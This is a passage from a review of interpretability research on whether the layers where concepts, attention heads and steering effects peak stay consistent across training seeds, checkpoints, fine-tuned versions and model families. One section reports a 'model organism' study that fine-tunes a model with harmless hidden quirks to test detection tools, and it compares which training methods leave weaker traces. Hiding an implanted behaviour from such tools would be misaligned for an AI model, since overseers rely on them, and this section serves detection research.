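This result has two limits. Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the original models, so they know where attention is strongest in the nine copies, but not whether the copies depend on it. They also attribute the differences to the initial weights, describing the copies as trained on the same sequence of batches. But according to van der Wal and colleagues, each new seed also changed the make-up of the batches, so either the weights or the batches could be responsible.

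### When heads appear and where

The previous-token heads that Trott tracked in four sizes of Pythia are called one-back heads. A head's score is its average attention from each token to the one before it:

one-back score = average over tokens i ≥ 2 of attention(i → i − 1)

Strong one-back heads appeared between about 512 and 2,000 training steps in every model size. Among models of the same size, the curves of maximum one-back attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99. The heads' positions were much less consistent.

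This contrast between timing and position partly reflects how each was measured. Two curves that both start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly even if one rises somewhat later, whereas a head in layer 4 does not match one in layer 3. The positional result also depends on the definition of a one-back head. When Trott divided attention to the previous token by attention to the token itself, the results on position changed but those on timing did not.

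The smallest model's one-back heads also tended to be in layer 3 or 4, but this is probably much the same observation as the finding on ambiguous words, not an independent replication. Both studies use the same nine copies, and in the test sentences the word that settles the meaning comes directly before the ambiguous one. When Rivière and Trott inserted words to make phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb", the strongest head in the original model attended mainly to "of", so it seems to be a one-back head that happens to help with ambiguity.

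### Middle layers are the hardest to match

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads without first identifying what they do. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 50 copies of each 2-, 4- or 8-layer model and five of each 12-layer model. For each head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern, measured by cosine similarity averaged over 100 prompts. A head's stability is the similarity of its best match, averaged over all the other copies.

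In an 8-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in models with more layers. The comparison among the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models is better evidence for this trend, because the 12-layer models also had different training data and far fewer copies.

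The dip in stability in the middle layers could partly reflect how much heads within a layer differ from one another, so it does not have to mean that heads there change more between runs. The same study found that heads in early and late layers resemble one another, while those in middle layers are the most distinct. If eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each will have a close match in another copy of the model whatever happened in training, while a distinctive head has only one good counterpart. Stability also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so the 0.70 is specific to the prompts used.

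In a second version of the search, which is more relevant to claims about layers, Bali and colleagues looked for each head's best match in any layer of the other copy. Most heads matched a head in the same layer, but in the middle of the model many of the best matches were in neighbouring layers. This gives some support to claims that name a band of layers, but it weakens claims that name a single middle layer.

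Training settings also affected stability. AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads in the deeper models clearly more stable than plain Adam did. The two optimizers produced models that predicted text almost equally well.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the attention heads, but they scored the heads by cosine similarity and the stream by a measure that ignores rotations of the whole space, so the two scores are not on the same scale. If the stream is more stable, that would favour probes, which usually read it.

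The MultiBERTs show a different pattern across layers. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) learned mappings to align the 25 models with one another, separately at each layer, and measured the distance that remained. It was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6, then grew through layers 7 to 12 to more than 0.06. The best layers for probing syntax in BERT-base, 5 to 9, fall in both ranges. However, the distance does not show whether a peak moves, because two models can have quite different vectors at layer 8 and both be easiest to probe there.

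### Why behaviour can replicate when location does not

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions, so the layer where a computation happens matters only if it affects those predictions. The residual stream carries results forward, so a head in either layer 3 or layer 4 can supply the same information to layer 5.

The main constraint on where a step can happen is order, since a component can use only what earlier ones have written. Suppose a behaviour needs three steps in a fixed order, each in a different layer. A 6-layer model has 20 ways to place them, and a 12-layer model has 220. Many of these may work about equally well. Which one a model learns then probably depends on chance, because a head that starts with a slight advantage improves first, and once it does the job, other heads gain little from learning the same step.

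A head's layer is still less arbitrary than its number within that layer. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is, so nobody should expect the same head number in a new copy. Layers do have an order, which may be why the smallest Pythia's heads cluster in layers 3 and 4 instead of spreading over all six.

This suggests that the depth at which a concept becomes readable in a layer scan can shift a little between runs. Averaging several runs would hide the shift. If the score jumps at layer 3 in half of the runs and at layer 4 in the others, the average rises in two smaller steps, even though each run has a single jump.

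There is strong evidence that broad patterns of behaviour replicate across training runs. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a stage of training at which Pythia-160M does worse than chance on prompts that repeat a name. Across nine runs, accuracy at the low point averaged 27.7%, and changing the second occurrence of the name to a different one helped in all nine. Three runs varied the overall seed, three varied only the data order, and three varied only the initial weights. Repeating the search for heads on runs like these would show whether data order or initial weights can move a head to another layer.

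A model's individual predictions replicate less well than its overall accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues compared how separately trained copies of the same model answered multiple-choice questions, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. By the end of training, the copies had similar overall accuracy but scored about 0.5 for agreement.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much copies of Pythia differ in their next-token probabilities. The copies first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They grew apart between steps 256 and 2,000, then slowly converged again. The smallest models barely reconverged and ended about as far apart as they began.

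The best evidence that heads change layers comes from the smallest models. It would therefore be wrong to assume that a copy with its head in layer 3 computes the same function as a copy with its head in layer 4. The two have similar average abilities but may handle particular sentences differently.

### How peaks move during pretraining

The best layer at an earlier checkpoint can differ from the best layer in the final model. Rivière and Trott tracked the original 14-million-parameter model at layer 3, the best layer at the end of training. The score at that layer dipped between steps 5,000 and 50,000. The curve was smoother when they used the best layer at each checkpoint, so another layer did better for part of that period. The two curves still had a correlation of 0.96, which suggests that the choice of layer made little difference to the overall course of learning.

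The component responsible can also change while the layer stays the same. Disabling one of the two layer 3 heads did more harm early in training, and disabling the other did more harm later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". Someone who studied only the final model would miss the first head's earlier role.

Tracking a single layer through training cannot show whether the peak has moved. Rubin and colleagues plotted how well a probe at layer 24 of OLMo 3 32B identifies a disturbed sentence over the course of pretraining. They say they chose this setting after looking at all the results. If the probe gets worse, the information could have faded or become clearer at another layer. Their error bars come from three data seeds, so they do not cover variation between training runs.

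Van der Wal and colleagues probed models for seven tasks, including part of speech and dependencies, using a weighted sum of all layers, much as Tenney and colleagues did. Performance on most tasks levelled off after about 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps in all but the smallest models. The information therefore remained available, but these results don't show whether it stayed at the same depth.

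The probes were still changing at the end of training, when the spaces they used at consecutive checkpoints differed by an angle of about 20°. Some of this change may be noise from retraining the probes, but it is a reason to refit the probe at each checkpoint even after its score stops improving.

### Base models and their chat versions

Instruction tuning starts from a finished base model, so its effect on layers could be much smaller than that of a new pretraining seed. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions and reports different results for different concepts:

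- Facts stayed in the same locations.
- The truthfulness direction was very similar before and after, and steering with it worked across versions.
- The refusal direction changed, and directions from the base model transferred poorly to the post-trained one.

The first finding is directly about location, but the other two are about directions, which can stay much the same while the best layer changes. This could happen in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the truth directions are similar. The refusal result is a good reason not to reuse a direction from the base model, but it doesn't show whether the best layer stays the same.

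For syntax, the only direct evidence comes from the small Qwen3 pair that Lu and colleagues tested. The patching peak was in a later layer in the instruction-tuned version. The probe peak moved by two layers, which is too little to treat as real when the test used 48 sentences.

### The Model Organism Lottery

In this field, a model organism is a language model that researchers train to have a known odd behaviour so they can test tools for detecting it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo2-1B harmless quirks such as favouring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods to instil each quirk, and adjusted the methods so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. All the OLMo versions come from the same pretraining run, so any differences between them arose afterwards.

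The model has 16 layers, numbered from 0. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, worked well at both layer 7 and layer 14. One layer often did much better than the other, but there was "no discernible trend" in which one. Steering at layer 7 worked better than steering at later layers for the Italian food quirk and worse for the submarine quirk.

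A third tool, the logit lens, converts a layer's activations into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Szablewski and colleagues applied the lens to the difference in activations between the altered model and the model it came from. The table gives the average total probability of submarine-related words. "Mixed" means that half of the training data was unrelated to the quirk.

| Training method | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
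|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, within the original post-training | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs added afterwards, mixed | 0.0002 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs added afterwards, unmixed | 0.0003 | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Example conversations, mixed | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Example conversations, unmixed | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.687 |

Layer 15 scores highest for every training method, which is unsurprising for a tool that reads each layer through the model's output step. But the ranking of the methods depends on the layer. Of the five methods, training on unmixed example conversations leaves the weakest trace at layer 14 and by far the strongest at layer 15. A team that looked only at layer 14 and a team that looked only at layer 15 would draw opposite conclusions about which method hides a quirk best.

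The study shows that a layer that works for one fine-tuned version of a model may work poorly for another, even when both behave alike. It tested only three layers, which is too few to locate a peak, so it does not show that training methods move one.

Szablewski and colleagues also tested the effect of the fine-tuning seed by training one quirk, false beliefs about baking cakes, with three data orders. The scores varied little compared with the differences between training methods. But they chose a quirk that their tools detected poorly in most versions, so the scores had little room to vary. Their main scores also take the best of two or three layers, so a stable score could come from a different layer each time.

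### Where evidence is missing

A literature search found no study comparing the best layer for refusal or truthfulness across pretraining seeds. The evidence on these two concepts comes from separate model families or from base and chat versions that share their pretraining.

The gap is partly due to a lack of suitable models. The Pythia copies stop at 410 million parameters and have no chat training, so they are poorly suited to studying refusal. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, a size at which truth probes work well, but the developers had not released the checkpoints by early 2025.

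Models trained from different seeds already exist for testing claims about syntax and factual recall. Researchers could use the 25 MultiBERTs to test directly whether the syntax peaks in BERT-base stay between layers 5 and 9 across seeds. For factual recall, another group introduced ten GPT-2 runs in 2021, including some the size of GPT-2 Medium, the model Meng and colleagues traced. Running causal tracing on those Medium-sized runs would show whether the peak in the early and middle MLP layers comes from the training recipe or from a particular seed.

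Such a test has to separate real movement of the peak from the noise in a flat profile. It helps to compute a confidence set of layers for each copy. If the sets overlap, there is no clear evidence that the peak moved. Some runs are also atypical. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs among the 50 Pythia runs had sudden spikes in training error and unusual accuracy, and a researcher with only one of those two would not be able to tell that it was atypical.

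The number of copies limits how strong the conclusion can be. If nine copies all peak in the same band, up to 28% of runs could still peak elsewhere, at 95% confidence. If 25 copies agree, that limit falls to 11%.

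## Comparing layers between models of different size and family

Researchers can compare copies of one model layer by layer, but to compare a 28-layer model with a 64-layer one, they need a rule for deciding which layers correspond. Three rules are common, and they can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

### Three rules for matching layers

Suppose a concept peaks at layer l of a model with L layers. In a model with M layers, the rules predict these peaks:

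- **Index:** l
- **Relative depth:** l × M / L
- **Distance from the last layer:** M − (L − l)

Suppose a concept is at layer l of a model with L layers, and a second model has d more layers. The index rule (same layer number) predicts no shift, the distance rule (same distance from the final layer) predicts a shift of d, and relative depth predicts a shift of (l / L) × d. The last prediction always falls between the other two, so the rules are hard to tell apart unless the models differ a lot in depth.

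Each rule assumes something different about what extra layers do. The index rule fits a step that finishes a fixed number of layers after the input, and the distance rule fits one that happens a fixed number of layers before the output. The relative depth rule fits if every step takes up proportionally more layers in a deeper model.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations, meaning wrong answers, in three Qwen3 models. They used datasets of trivia questions, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and took the median best layer across the three. They probed at two token positions, one just before the answer and one near its end.

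| | Qwen3-0.6B (28 layers) | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Qwen3-32B (64 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer: best layer | 19 | 25 | 53 |
| Relative depth | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Layers to the end | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Near the end of the answer: best layer | 19 | 25 | 57 |
| Relative depth | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Layers to the end | 9 | 11 | 7 |

The peak before the answer moves by 34 layers when measured by layer index, but by only two when measured by distance from the end. Its relative depth is the same in the two smaller models and later in the largest. Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that distance from the end is the more stable description.

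The evidence for that conclusion comes from only one model, the one with 64 layers. If we start from layer 19 of the smallest model, relative depth predicts layer 24 in the 36-layer model and the distance rule predicts layer 27. The actual peak is at layer 25, so relative depth is slightly more accurate. In the 64-layer model, relative depth predicts layer 43 and the distance rule predicts layer 55. The actual peaks are at layers 53 and 57, so the distance rule is clearly more accurate.

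The peak also depends more on the dataset than on the size of the model. Before the answer, the median distance from the peak to the last layer is 15 layers for trivia, 11 for mathematics and 9 for medicine. Near the end of the answer, it is 15, 9 and 3. Someone who picked a layer using trivia questions and used it for medical ones could be off by 12 layers, even with the right rule for matching layers between models.

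Each of these medians is based on only three values. At least one of those values, the best layer for Qwen3-0.6B on medical questions, is close to arbitrary because the probe had an AUROC of 0.514, barely better than guessing. That model's median could therefore fall anywhere between the best layers for the other two datasets.

*ADEPT* (2025) reports that the most important weights in three Qwen3 models are concentrated in the first 10 layers regardless of total depth, which fits matching layers by index. But those models have either 28 or 36 layers, so matching by relative depth would predict a shift of only three layers. In Llama3-8B, the important weights are spread more widely across layers.

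*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) supports comparing layers by relative depth. It applied the logit lens to questions about how two people are related, and the answers became readable about two thirds of the way through every model. The exact depth differed between families but was consistent within them. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) looked at which layers matter for reciting memorized text, and found similar profiles across sizes of Pythia, with an average similarity close to 0.9, but less similar profiles between families.

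Evidence from vision models also gives relative depth some support. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026), layers at similar relative depths usually predicted each other best, although one model, iGPT, was an exception. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) found that relative depth carries some information about which layers are similar but does not adequately explain the differences.

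### Seven models and no common depth

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) also probed for hallucinations before the answer, but in seven models from three families. It reports each best layer as a percentage of depth. The layer numbers and distances below are calculated from those percentages, which appear to be the layer number, counted from 0, divided by the highest layer number.

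| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers to the end | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 1 | 9% | 10 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 5 | 45% | 6 | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0 | 0% | 23 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 11 | 47% | 12 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 28 | 59% | 19 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 8 | 25% | 23 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 23 | 85% | 4 | 0.630 |

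None of the three rules aligns these peaks. Roy and colleagues conclude that the best layer varies systematically with scale and architecture, though they call Pythia-6.9B an anomaly. The rank correlation between model size and relative depth is 0.64. With seven pairs of unrelated values, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur about 14% of the time.

Flat profiles could produce all of this scatter. The seven reported relative depths have a standard deviation of 0.30, which is about what we would expect if every layer of every model were equally good and the best layer were therefore random.

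The scores are too noisy to rule out flat profiles, though this match does not prove that the profiles are flat. Roy and colleagues used 500 trivia questions, and GPT-2 Small answered only about 66 correctly. With so few correct answers, an AUROC of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.035. For Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 64% correctly, the standard error is about 0.025. Layers that differ by two or three points could easily swap ranks on new questions. Pythia-160M scored below chance, so its best layer is meaningless.

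The result for Pythia-410M may be an error, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge. They describe 0% depth as the embedding layer. If every prompt ended with the same token, the embeddings at that position would be identical and could not predict anything about the question.

Mrykhin and Malykh probably found a more regular pattern partly because they studied one family and had far more data. They trained each probe on at least 6,473 questions and used another 1,000 for validation. The signal was also stronger for most of their probes, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.82.

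Choosing a depth before seeing the results avoids selection bias, but the results can still be noisy. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared how models represent prompts about attitudes and control prompts at 75% relative depth, which was chosen in advance, and later checked four other depths. The largest departure from zero was at 75% in Qwen and at 50% in Phi, but every 95% interval included zero, so the study gives no reason to think that the two models differ.

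### Four stages of inference

The best evidence for regularity across model families concerns broad stages of processing. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied 16 text-generating models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama and Qwen families, with 12 to 48 layers, and proposed four stages. The GPT-2 and Pythia models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-prediction accuracy when single layers were deleted or neighbouring ones swapped, and changes to the middle layers did the least damage.

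| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up meaning from context | Probes for word meaning peak near the middle |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn meaning into candidates for the next token | The logit lens becomes more certain from about the midpoint |
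| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens become common in the last layers |

The second stage used probes trained to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. The word's meaning could therefore be read from the model's layers before its next-token prediction had settled.

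For the last two stages, they classified MLP neurons by their output weights. A prediction neuron strongly raises the probability of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers it. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and were most common about 85% of the way through the layers, after which suppression neurons outnumbered them. When they ran blocks of late layers twice, the final prediction became more certain, which fits the idea that these layers sharpen it.

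The stages describe averages. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The amount of each activity also varies between models. The best Phi models had five to eight times the density of prediction and suppression neurons found in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues call the stages a hypothesis in the abstract of the 2025 conference version, but called them a framework in an earlier version.

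### What other work adds to the stages

The special role of the first layer has the firmest support. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already found that deleting any layer except the first barely affected how well a model predicted text. The importance of the last layer varies more between models. Swapping the last two layers harmed some models as much as disturbing the first, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions after the swap.

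*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examined the first stage using only the model's weights. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) drew parallels between the four stages and processing in models that make predictions from tables of data. In those models, the second stage builds features from the table's labels instead of from surrounding words, so the stages carried over only in modified form.

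Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found a related pattern in 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families. The models chose between answers on 12 benchmarks. At each layer, Eliasof measured how many independent directions the differences between the prompt's tokens spread over:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p(i) log p(i))

Here p(i) is the share of the variation along direction i. If ten directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 10. If one has 90% and another 10%, it is about 1.4. In all 14 models, the effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose again. The ability to tell good answers from bad ones appeared well after the minimum, which fits a late prediction stage.

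This is good evidence for a common shape but poor evidence for a common layer, because the main comparison sampled only five depths (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%). If the lowest sampled value is at 50% in a 32-layer model, the true minimum could be anywhere between layers 8 and 24. Eliasof also scanned every layer in some additional tests, and the minimum and the compressed region around it persisted when the prompts changed.

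Some results fit the later stages less well. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found that the probability of family-relation words dipped in the last layers of almost all models, although sharpening might be expected to favour plausible answers. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found that the logit lens gave Gemma 2 9B's top token a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. Lad and colleagues expected certainty to build from the middle layers, but they had not tested Gemma models. The logit lens can also be misleading in early layers, whose vectors are not yet ready for output.

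### Why stages can be stable when peaks are not

In any family of language models, the first layers have to start combining separate tokens, and the last layers have to produce a prediction.

The middle is less constrained. Neighbouring layers can often swap places without much harm, and several of them may make a concept about equally readable, which produces a broad hump instead of a sharp peak. Suppose the true accuracy at layer l of a 32-layer model is

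accuracy = 0.90 − 0.04 × ((l − 16) / 8)²

Accuracy is 0.90 at layer 16 and 0.74 at layer 32, a difference that a modest experiment would detect. But the nine layers from 12 to 20 are all within 0.01 of the highest accuracy. With a few hundred test items, any of them could score highest, so two studies could both find the concept clearest in the middle layers but report best layers that are eight apart.

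Stages also combine more evidence than a peak layer does. Lad and colleagues ran most of their measurements on a million tokens and looked for trends across many layers, while a peak is just the layer with the highest score. Even if one layer really is best, a small change in the model can move the peak without changing the overall pattern of scores across layers.

### How reading the activations moves the profile

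A difference between two models may come from the measurement. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how common, concrete or pleasant they are. Five were encoders like BERT, which use the text on both sides of a word, and five were text generators. The researchers obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 natural sentences.

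The method changed the layer profiles about as much as the model or architecture did. Isolated words gave sharper, later peaks, while words in context gave flatter profiles, with scores at 80% to 90% of their maximum through much of the network. If one researcher uses isolated words in Qwen and another uses sentences in Mistral, they cannot tell whether a difference in peaks comes from the model or the method.

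Which layer is best can also depend on the score used. Tikhomirova and Wulff mainly used selectivity, which adjusts for performance on a control task with shuffled labels. In encoders, 7% of the best layers by selectivity were in the last fifth of the model, compared with 30% by the unadjusted score. In text generators, less than 1% were there by either score.

Two findings were more consistent across models than the exact peaks. The last layer was the best by selectivity in none of the 580 combinations of model and property, although about 19 would be expected if all layers were equally likely. The order in which properties became readable was also similar across models. For example, a word's frequency tended to be readable in earlier layers than its pleasantness or concreteness. With averaged sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' orders was above 0.30, and it reached more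 than 0.70 among models of the same architecture. But many of the 58 properties overlap, so they provide less evidence than 58 independent ones would.

Architecture and training can also cause real differences. Syntax was easiest to read from different layers in ELECTRA and XLNet than in BERT, and attention in early layers had a more visible effect on factual recall in Qwen than in most GPT models.

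### One instruction, twenty layers

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) tried to explain why one earlier study had found emotions in early layers and another in intermediate ones, in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*. They trained probes to recognize six emotions from the last token of the prompt, and varied the instructions. These are the results for Twitter messages in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0.

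| Prompt | Best accuracy | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Message without an instruction | 0.57 | 3, 4, 6 and 7 |
| Instruction to identify the emotion | 0.81 | 25–27 |
| Longer instruction with the same intent | 0.58 | 5–9 |
| Instruction with worked examples | 0.78 | 24–26 |

Adding an instruction moved the peak by about twenty layers in the same model with the same messages. Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest that when the model has to name the emotion next, it keeps information about the emotion at the last token until the final layer. Without the instruction, later layers can replace that information with whatever helps to predict the next word.

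The longer instruction complicates this explanation because it also asked for the emotion, yet its profile looked like the one without any instruction. The researchers had matched its length to the prompt with worked examples, so something in the wording other than length must explain why the two gave different results.

In the same study, matching layers by relative depth worked on one dataset but not on another. The researchers also computed a direction for each emotion and recorded the layer where it worked best. On text that a language model had written to express emotions clearly, the median best layer was 19.5 of 32 in Llama and 26.5 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, or relative depths of 0.61 and 0.63. On Twitter messages, the medians were 29 and 33, or 0.91 and 0.79. The close match on the first dataset may partly be luck, because accuracy there was at or near 100% and many layers may have tied.

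### Steering methods across 14 families

Steering also varies widely between models. Da Silva and colleagues tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two are meant to make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite, without examples in the prompt. One adds a function vector, the average output of selected attention heads, to the residual stream. The other replaces the stream at one layer with a task vector, which is the stream's value from a prompt that includes examples.

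The researchers counted how often each method reached at least 90% of the accuracy that the model achieved with five examples in its prompt.

| Method | Combinations of model and task that reached 90% |
|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 35% |

Even these rates are optimistic. For a 32-layer model, the full search for function vectors covers 2,048 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads. Da Silva and colleagues scored each combination on 50 word pairs and kept the highest score. At an accuracy of 50%, a score from 50 pairs has a standard error of 7 points, so some of the winning settings would do worse on new pairs.

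The best layer for steering varied widely across models and tasks, and steering had no effect at any layer in some models. If steering fails at a layer chosen because it worked in another model, the layer may be wrong, or the method may not work at any layer of the new model. Only a search over the new model's layers can distinguish the two.

The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. It raised accuracy on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, but most other models improved little or not at all, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. Choosing the earlier layer from different halves or quarters of the network did not change the overall result. In the models whose profiles were examined, right and wrong answers tended to become more probable at the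 same layer, so comparing that layer with the last did little to distinguish them.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size, attention type and other design features. They found no clear pattern, apart from the unusual behaviour of Gemma 2 9B. The models also differ in training data and methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one feature.
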